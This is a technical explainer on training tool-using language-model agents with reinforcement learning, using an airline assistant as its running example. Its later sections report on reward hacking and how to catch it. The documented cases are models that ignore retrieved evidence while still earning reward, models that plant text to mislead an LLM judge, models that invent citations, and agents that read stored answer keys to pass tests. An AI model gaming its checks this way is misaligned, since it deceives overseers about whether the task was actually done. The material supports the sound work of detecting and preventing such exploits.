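To choose better values, they measured how well each kind of turn predicted success across 5,952 attempts. The gap in the table is the frequency of that kind of turn in successful attempts minus its frequency in failed ones, in percentage points.

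| Kind of turn | Initial reward | Gap | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference call | 1.0 | +67.1 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 0.5 to 0.99 | +8.4 | 0.5 or more |
| Look-up | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Change that isn't in the reference | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| Error | −0.1 | −76.0 | −0.1 |

Modecrua and colleagues call this procedure Iterative Reward Calibration. It is meant to set each reward in proportion to its correlation with success, set weak correlations to 0, check that the resulting advantages have the intended signs, and repeat. But the revised values look more like judgement calls, since errors and unlisted changes both get −0.1 even though one gap is almost 50 times the other.

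The large gap for exact matches also follows almost by definition. An attempt succeeds when its database matches the one that the reference calls produce, so successful attempts will usually contain those calls. Look-ups can be necessary even when their gap is near zero. If every attempt searches for flights before booking, searching can't predict which attempts succeed. Giving look-ups a reward of 0 is reasonable while the model already makes them, but it wouldn't teach a model to start making them.

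The researchers also changed the advantage formula so that each turn gets credit for later rewards, discounted by 10% per turn, and they cut the separate outcome term to 30% of its former weight. A flight search four turns before a correct booking therefore gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the booking's reward.

With this formula, the initial reward for look-ups would have been a serious mistake. Ten different look-ups in a row at 0.3 each would add 1.95 to the discounted total of the first one, while a successful outcome right after them would add only 0.35. Setting the look-up reward to 0 removes the incentive to make look-ups just to collect reward.

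### How strong is the airline result?

The models attempted 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench four times each. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training | 30B model, single attempt | 30B model, all four attempts | 4B model, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | – | 63.8 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 54.0 | 30.0 | – |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward only | 68.0 | 44.0 | 64.6 |
| MT-GRPO, initial turn rewards | 54.0 | 28.0 | 57.3 |
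| Calibrated turn rewards | 69.5 | 53.0 | 66.7 |

Intuitive turn rewards left both models worse than before training, and calibrated rewards gave the best scores. But with calibrated rewards, the 30-billion-parameter model scored only 1.5 points higher than with outcome reward alone, a difference of three conversations out of 200. The margin of error on each score would be more than plus or minus six points even if all 200 conversations were independent, which they aren't, because they include four attempts at the same task.

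The 14-point gap between outcome reward and the initial turn rewards is too large to dismiss as chance, but the runs also used different learning rates, 0.000003 for the outcome-only run and 0.000001 for the other. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to this difference, 25% to turn rewards that spread the training signal over uninformative turns, and 5% to advantages with the wrong sign. By this estimate, which the paper doesn't derive, the rewards account for about four points, including less than one from the wrong-sign advantages for look-ups.

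The two outcome-only runs are also puzzling. If the outcome is the only reward, MT-GRPO's formula gives every turn the same advantage, as GRPO does, yet one run scored 68.0% after 60 steps and the other scored 54.0% after 480. The smaller model also got much worse after step 70 of its outcome-only run, so the length of training may explain more of the gap than the choice of method. A developer who saw only the 54.0% would conclude that outcome reward harms the model.

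Some figures differ between the paper's tables. The smaller model's best result is 66.7% in the main table but 68.0% in the table of all versions, and another table gives 69.3% for the version with 66.7%. A score of 66.7% isn't possible with exactly 200 conversations, and 53.0% of 50 tasks would be 26.5 tasks.

Modecrua and colleagues trained on the original τ-bench and state that its tasks don't overlap with the τ²-bench tasks they used for testing. This claim needs checking, because Barres, Dong and colleagues present only the telecom domain of τ²-bench as new and describe the airline and retail domains as "verified". Their airline domain has the same numbers of tasks, users, flights and reservations as τ-bench's. *MUA-RL* (2025), which covers reinforcement learning with simulated users, also describes τ²-bench as adding 114 telecom tasks to the two existing domains.

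If the test tasks are corrected versions of the training tasks, the gain from 58.0% to 69.5% may partly come from memorization. The comparison between reward designs would be less affected, since every version trained on the same tasks. Comparing the two task files could settle whether the tasks overlap.

Kirgis and colleagues found that half of the original airline tasks also have faults. A later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026). In two of them, customers try a workaround under the same policy clause, but the revised answers allow it in one and refuse it in the other.

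The smaller model, trained on airline tasks, scored 77.4% on retail tasks and 32.0% on telecom tasks. The paper gives no scores for the untrained model in those two domains, so these results don't show whether the training generalizes.

### When training collapses

Outcome reward can fail much more badly than it did in the airline experiment. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The reward was 1 if the final state was right and the attempt contained the necessary calls, and 0 otherwise. With GRPO alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 3.5% to 0, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

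The failure involved control tokens, which mark where a tool call begins and ends and where the model's turn ends. At first the models kept tool calls and ordinary messages separate, but then stray control tokens began to appear in ordinary messages. Eventually the smaller model typically produced only the token that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the token that ends the turn. An airline assistant in this state would neither book a flight nor answer the customer.

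In the training logs of the smaller model, the reward dropped suddenly and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, jumped and stayed high. The stray markers appeared earlier. A developer can therefore get some warning by sorting outputs into four groups and plotting their frequencies, as Hao and colleagues did:

- valid tool calls
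- ordinary messages without stray markers
- outputs with missing or misplaced markers
- outputs with no content except markers

Once every attempt fails, the reward provides nothing to lead the model back.

The collapsed model kept most of its skill at using tools, but training had damaged its ability to write calls in one format. Hao and colleagues tested the smaller model on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. In the call format used in training, it scored 0, down from 31.6% before training. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75%, close to the original 26.00%.

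Hao and colleagues then compared ways to prevent the collapse using supervision, meaning examples or hints that show the model what to do. The table gives average percentage scores on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks at the end of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 12.50 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 16.75 | 20.00 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 1.50 |
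| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with one correct solution in each group of eight | 1.50 | 0 |
| GRPO with hints for two attempts in eight | 0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO alternating with fine-tuning on failed tasks | 20.00 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.75 | 19.50 |

Of the approaches that combined GRPO with supervision, only alternating between the two worked for both models. After a period of GRPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the tasks it had failed on every attempt. In the last version, GPT-5-mini also commented on the model's attempts, and the model trained on those comments too.

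Adding correct solutions or hints during GRPO did little. Hao and colleagues suggest that training on text the model wouldn't have written itself shifts its probabilities too quickly. Fine-tuning before GRPO protected the older model, but the newer one improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse to a mismatch in format, since the GRPO prompts contained an empty block for the model's reasoning and the fine-tuning examples did not.

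Alternating lowered scores on unfamiliar formats. In ACEBench's own format, the older model scored 8.75% after alternating and 12.00% with reflections, down from 26.00% before any training. An airline that plans to change its call format would have to test for this drop.

The study covers two very small models and one small set of tasks. It shows that malformed markers become more common as the models fail, but not why GRPO makes those markers more likely. Hao and colleagues also didn't test a separate reward for valid format, which would be easy to try.

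### Outcome reward or turn rewards

Outcome reward lets the assistant choose how to complete the task, for example by booking HX480 first and adding the bag in a second call. Modecrua and colleagues' turn rewards would give the booking 0.9 and the second call −0.1, because neither call is in the reference. Their results suggest that outcome reward can do nearly as well as carefully calibrated turn rewards, at least for a model that already succeeds in more than half its attempts. They note that *WebAgent-R1*, a study of web navigation, also found outcome reward better than more frequent rewards.

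The case for turn rewards is strongest when success is rare. Hao and colleagues' smaller model had a success rate of 3.5%. At that rate, about three-quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, if attempts are independent. In those groups, a turn reward could still favour an attempt that got one call right. Hao and colleagues didn't test turn rewards, so we don't know whether they would have prevented the collapse.

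*PACT* (2026) scores each turn by how well its calls match the reference calls, then averages the resulting advantage with one for the whole attempt. It compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn in attempts that lasted that long. This comparison is still rough, because the third turn may be a search in one conversation and a booking in another.

The relative size of the two signals has to be checked after normalization. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), which deals with agents that can operate a computer through its screen or through tools, adds a bonus of 0.1 to the advantage of a successful tool call. Look-ups and repeated calls get no bonus, so the agent can't gain by repeating a call. But the outcome changes the advantage of each step by only about 0.07, and a call can get the bonus even if the task fails. If an airline assistant booked the wrong flight, the booking call would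 get an advantage of about −0.07 + 0.10 = +0.03, and training would slightly reinforce it. Giving the bonus only to calls that exactly match a reference call would prevent this.

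## How models pass the checks without doing the task

A checker that tests only the final answer and the format of the calls can't detect whether the assistant used what its tools returned. An assistant that has memorized rule 7.2 can search the fare rules, ignore the result and explain the rule from memory. The attempt still gets the full reward because the call is well formed and the answer is right.

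### Searches that the model ignores

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) define tool-call hacking as a model earning high rewards for valid calls and correct answers when its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. They list two possible signs of it: reliance on one tool or one fixed pattern of calls, and reasoning and answers that stay the same when the tool results change meaningfully.

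Here the term covers only tools that retrieve text. A model that ignores its calculator usually gives a wrong number, but it can often answer a question without using the passage it retrieved.

Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher, an agent that learns from rewards for format and correct answers, with a larger set of tools. Afterwards, 94.6% of its calls went to web search, which returns short snippets, and 3.2% went to the browser, which reads the pages. They explain that once one tool reliably earns reward early in training, the model calls it more and more and gets little practice with the others.

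They track the variety of tools with

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the model uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. For an airline assistant with three tools, shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.36. H fell as DeepResearcher trained.

A model can have a low H and still use its results, because some questions need only one tool. But DeepResearcher gained little from the larger tool set, scoring lower than the original two-tool version on five of seven question sets.

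To look for the second sign, the researchers replaced the text of a tool result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next step. The researchers describe this as a consistent pattern, but they show only one example and don't report how often it happened.

Some small models have also hedged during training by calling tools more often than they needed to. The logs then show a rising number of calls per attempt, and a penalty for extra calls counters this. The penalty can't catch a model that makes a single necessary search and ignores the result.

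### How Proof-of-Use checks the evidence

Ma and colleagues make the model identify its evidence as it works. The software gives every returned passage an identifier. From the second step on, the model must begin each step by marking the last result as helpful or not. If it was helpful, the model lists the identifiers of the passages it relies on.

A program scores each declaration +1 if it meets three conditions, and −1 otherwise:

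- The tags are valid.
- A "yes" comes with at least one identifier and a "no" with none.
- Every identifier occurs in the last result.

The average over all declarations is the citation reward, R_cite. It is 0 if the model answers without using a tool.

A second reward tests whether the declaration depends on the text. The program picks a step with a valid declaration, alters the tool result, and measures how the probability of "yes" changes from q to q′.

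- If the model declared "yes", the program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic. The reward is q − q′.
- If the model declared "no", the program replaces one returned passage with text that a language model wrote to look relevant. The reward is q′ − q.

Suppose the model cites rule 7.2 and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the probability drops to 0.2 when a passage about volcanoes replaces the rule, the reward is 0.7, and if it stays at 0.9, the reward is 0. The test takes little compute because the program recomputes the probability of only one word and the model doesn't have to rewrite the attempt.

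The answer itself gets two scores between 0 and 1. A judge rates how far the cited passages support the answer (R_support) and whether the answer matches the reference (R_correct). The answer reward mixes them:

R_answer = α × R_support + (1 − α) × R_correct

α = σ(κ(τ − c))

Here c is a running average of R_correct over recent batches, τ is a threshold, κ sets how abruptly the mix shifts, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, c is low and α is high, so support counts for more. As the answers improve, the weight moves to correctness. The total reward is the average of R_cite, the altered-evidence reward and R_answer, or −1 if the format is invalid.

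The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5's solutions in this format, then trained it with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge accepted.

| Question set | DeepResearcher, two tools | DeepResearcher, more tools | Proof-of-Use, fine-tuning only | Proof-of-Use, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
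| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The variety of tools no longer collapsed. H moved up and down early in training and then settled at a middle value. Adding a useless tool also hurt the agent less than it hurt the two-tool DeepResearcher. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, the agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

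The accuracy gains look smaller on F1, the paper's other measure, which compares the answer with the reference. The two-tool DeepResearcher has a higher F1 than Proof-of-Use on TriviaQA (78.4 against 77.6) and Bamboogle (71.0 against 69.5), although the paper claims clear improvements in both measures on every set outside the training data. Proof-of-Use's gains over the DeepResearcher with more tools were larger on the judge's measure than on F1 in all seven sets. Its training reward also included a judge's score, so it may have partly learned what judges accept.

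Ma and colleagues also varied the rewards. They describe the results and plot the training curves without listing final scores:

- Altering the evidence twice per attempt instead of once made training more stable and the final result better.
- A fixed mix of support and correctness slowed early learning and lowered the final level.
- Without the support score, training became unstable and often collapsed late in the run.

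These runs suggest that the rewards for evidence help, but they don't show how much of the lead over DeepResearcher comes from those rewards. No run trained the fine-tuned model with only the usual rewards for format and correct answers, so part of the lead may come from fine-tuning on GPT-5's solutions. Fine-tuning can't account for all of it, because it gave much lower scores on its own.

### Can a model fake its use of evidence?

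The formulas leave room for it, although Ma and colleagues don't report that their model did so.

The easiest way to pass the checks without doing the task is to declare every result unhelpful. A "no" without identifiers is a valid declaration, so it earns the full R_cite. Suppose one assistant finds rule 7.2, cites it and answers correctly, while another makes a pointless search, declares the result unhelpful and gives the same answer from memory. Both get 0.7 for the altered evidence. The judge rates the first answer fully supported and the second, which cites nothing, unsupported.

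| Stage of training | Used the rule | Ignored the search |
|---|---|---|
| Early, α = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Late, α = 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The difference in reward is α/3, so the incentive to use the evidence weakens as the model gets better at answering. GRPO can still amplify a small difference if the attempts in a group are otherwise equal, but differences in correctness will usually outweigh it. This habit would appear in the logs as a growing share of results that the model declares unhelpful.

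A declared "yes" is harder to check. The assistant could cite rule 7.2, assign a low probability to "yes" when the text is about volcanoes, and earn full marks on every part of the reward while still taking its answer from memory. The altered-evidence test measures the assistant's verdict on the text, but the researchers define tool-call hacking as also concerning the answer. The assistant can also pass that test by recognizing the topic, which is enough to distinguish a fare rule from a passage about volcanoes.

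A stricter test would change "24 hours" to "48 hours" in rule 7.2 and check whether the assistant's answer changes too. This takes more compute, because the model has to generate the rest of the attempt again.

The test for a declared "no" has a different weakness. The more readily the model calls the inserted text helpful, the more reward it gets, even though the text only has to look relevant and may be false. A model that noticed the text was false would get less reward, so the test teaches the model to recognize the right topic but not to question the source.

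There is some evidence that the declarations reflect what the tool results contain. When a result contained only the word "content", the agent trained with Proof-of-Use declared it unhelpful and tried another tool. But that result closely resembles the altered results in its training, so the example doesn't show how the agent would handle a subtle change.

### Arguments that mislead the judge

A model can also write text that misleads the checker. Froger and colleagues saw this when they trained a model against Gaia2's verifier, which uses a judge to compare free-text arguments. The model learned to fill arguments with text that tricked the judge into accepting them. An added check stopped this.

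Suppose the customer wants an aisle seat and the airline's booking tool has a remarks field. The assistant might write "All details of this booking have been verified and match the request" there instead of the seat request, and a careless judge could accept it.

A developer can watch for misleading text in free-text arguments by plotting their length and reading the unusual ones. Limiting their length and banning code in the remarks field would make it harder for a model to mislead the checker, but can't stop every misleading sentence.

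### Citations that satisfy the checker

A model can pass a citation check by citing many sources for each claim. When the checker judges all the cited passages together, extra citations rarely lower the reward. For text, this failure is mostly inferred from the reward formulas, but the model that learned to make oversized crops of a page did something similar in training. A sign of the failure is a rise in the logged number of citations per claim, and rewarding citation precision counters it.

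**Models can limit their answers to claims that are easy to support.** The support score then rises while answers get shorter or contain fewer claims. The model that listed events in a text did this during training once it was rewarded for copying details accurately. Rewarding a model for including the facts that the answer should contain discourages this.

**Copied text in place of an answer.** Suppose the customer asks how much she would get back if she cancelled after two days, and the assistant pastes rule 7.2 into its reply. The quotation is real and supports the reply, which only repeats it, so both citation checks pass, but she still doesn't know the amount. This exact failure is hypothetical. The nearest case from training is the model that wrote a fluent, well-cited description but left out the name the question asked for. A developer can measure how much of each answer is copied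 word for word from its sources, and separately check whether the answer contains the amount.

**Invented references** pass only if the checker rewards citations without looking them up. With such a checker, the number of citations rises while the share that exist falls. Released models do invent references, but it is less clear that they learned this from a reward.

### Does a reward cause invented references?

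In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) investigated that question by asking 12 open models 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. He registered his hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The models came from three families, each with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and versions from three later stages of training. They had no search tool and had to cite from memory.

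Each model answered every question under four different instructions. A program looked up the citations in public indexes, and a judge with web access rechecked any the program hadn't confirmed. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Models | Question only | Request for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.04% | 0.77% |
| Models with later training | 34.18% | 73.70% |

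A longer answer has more room for citations, so one instruction called for a long answer without mentioning sources. With that instruction, the share for the later models was about 45%, well below the share with the request for citations.

The base models rarely cited anything, so their low figures aren't evidence that they were careful. When Naboulsi added three more models, one base model, from the Qwen family, behaved like the later ones. Its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when he asked for citations. The later models still showed a large increase.

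The study also tested whether training had taught models to fake sources specifically where real ones are hard to recall. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no correct source. If training had this effect, Naboulsi expected the rate to rise most steeply on questions with obscure sources. It rose on those questions from 4.78% in base models to 56.66% at the last stage, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was designed to find. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

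Most of the rise was already there after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. This suggests that imitation accounts for much of the effect. The rest could come from learning to follow instructions, because a model that does so may supply two citations when asked for them, even if it knows none. The study compares released models without varying the reward, so it can't separate these explanations from reward hacking.

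A careless reward would favor answers with more citations. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and whether the authors and journals looked plausible. It preferred the fully trained model's answers to the base model's in 85.78% of pairs, but in only 51.55% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, which is close to chance. The preference model had learned to favor answers with more citations, and the models that cited more also invented more.

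The exact rates should be treated with some caution. The judge was right about four times in five when it flagged a citation as invented, and it found 78% of the citations that had been labelled as invented. The author did all the labelling. A direct test of the reward would be to train the same model twice, rewarding every citation in one run and only citations that exist in the other.

### Predicting which flaw the model will exploit

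Testing a checker before training can reveal a dozen flaws without showing which one the model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from two numbers. One is how often the untrained model produces a certain kind of bad answer, and the other is how often the judge accepts it. With N attempts per training step,

exposure = N × (how often the model produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

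A flaw's exposure is the expected number of rewards per step that it produces at the start of training. Suppose training uses 256 attempts per step. The untrained assistant promises a full refund at any time in 2% of attempts, and the judge accepts half of these answers, so the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56. In 0.1% of attempts, the assistant writes "This answer is correct" without explaining anything, and the judge accepts 95% of these, so the exposure is 0.24. The first flaw should therefore spread sooner, even though the second looks worse in a test of the judge.

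Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems and whose only reward came from a judge. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model wrote these by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers mixed them into its fine-tuning data at different rates.

They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. In 12 runs the model began to exploit the judge, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The kind of answer the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the kind the model produced most often came first in only two.

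In six further runs, the researchers used only two kinds of worthless answer in each run, and their prediction was right every time. In four others, they blocked one kind with a rule, and the prediction was right in three. Blocking the flaw that had dominated before delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, because the model exploited a different flaw instead.

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. Fewer attempts in a group earned a reward on those problems, so a trick that the judge accepted got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones. An airline should therefore look most closely at the tasks its assistant rarely solves.

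A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) accepted far more answers consisting of a lone bracket. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once most answers in a group use that exploit, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. The method also needs a list of possible flaws, and a larger model may find one that isn't listed. All of the evidence comes from one small model, and mostly from answers that the researchers planted, so it is only a reasonable guess that the method would work for bookings or citations.

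For the airline, a developer could sample a few thousand attempts from the untrained assistant, sort the wrong ones by type of error, and measure how often the judge accepts each type. The developer should first fix the types with the most accepted errors.

### Watching a training run

Fixing one flaw in the checks may only lead the model to exploit another, so a developer has to keep looking for new ones during training. A practical routine has five parts.

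1. **Score held-out tasks with a different checker.** Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems that rewrite their own prompts to raise a score. He raises a warning whenever the score on the training tasks goes up but the score on held-out tasks doesn't. In reinforcement learning, the held-out tasks also need a stricter checker, such as a person who reads the answer and the database. If the same faulty judge scores both sets, a trick that works on any task will raise both scores together.

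2. **Include some tasks that no honest assistant can pass.** Wahi calls them canary cases. For example, the customer asks for the code of a fare rule that isn't in the database, and the answer key contains a random code. An assistant that passes has probably read the key or fooled the judge. In one of Wahi's systems, agents found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. These tasks must stay out of training, because a pass would earn a reward.

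3. **Alter the evidence.** Every few hundred steps, the developer can change the deadline in rule 7.2 from 24 to 48 hours and count how many answers follow the change. The assistant should also say that it found nothing when the search returns an empty page.

4. **Read attempts that earned high rewards.** If 5% of them use a trick, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. It is worth adding attempts on which two checks disagree, such as a judge that accepts the reply and a database without a booking.

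5. **Plot the counts over time.** Useful ones are calls per attempt for each tool, the variety of tools, citations per claim, claims per answer, and the length of free-text arguments. None of these proves cheating, but a sudden change shows which attempts to read.

A rise in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward pulls on the model's weights, may be another warning during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with a judge providing the reward. When the model began to fool the judge, the gradient norm rose and the true score collapsed. Penalizing large gradients prevented this. Their theory covers rewards that change sharply between similar answers, so the norm might not rise when a model fools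 a judge that accepts a wide range of wrong answers.

When one of these checks reveals a trick, fixing the checker may not be enough. If the assistant now fakes the booking every time, the corrected checker rejects every attempt and provides no training signal. The developer should return to a version of the model saved before the trick became common and resume training with the corrected checker.
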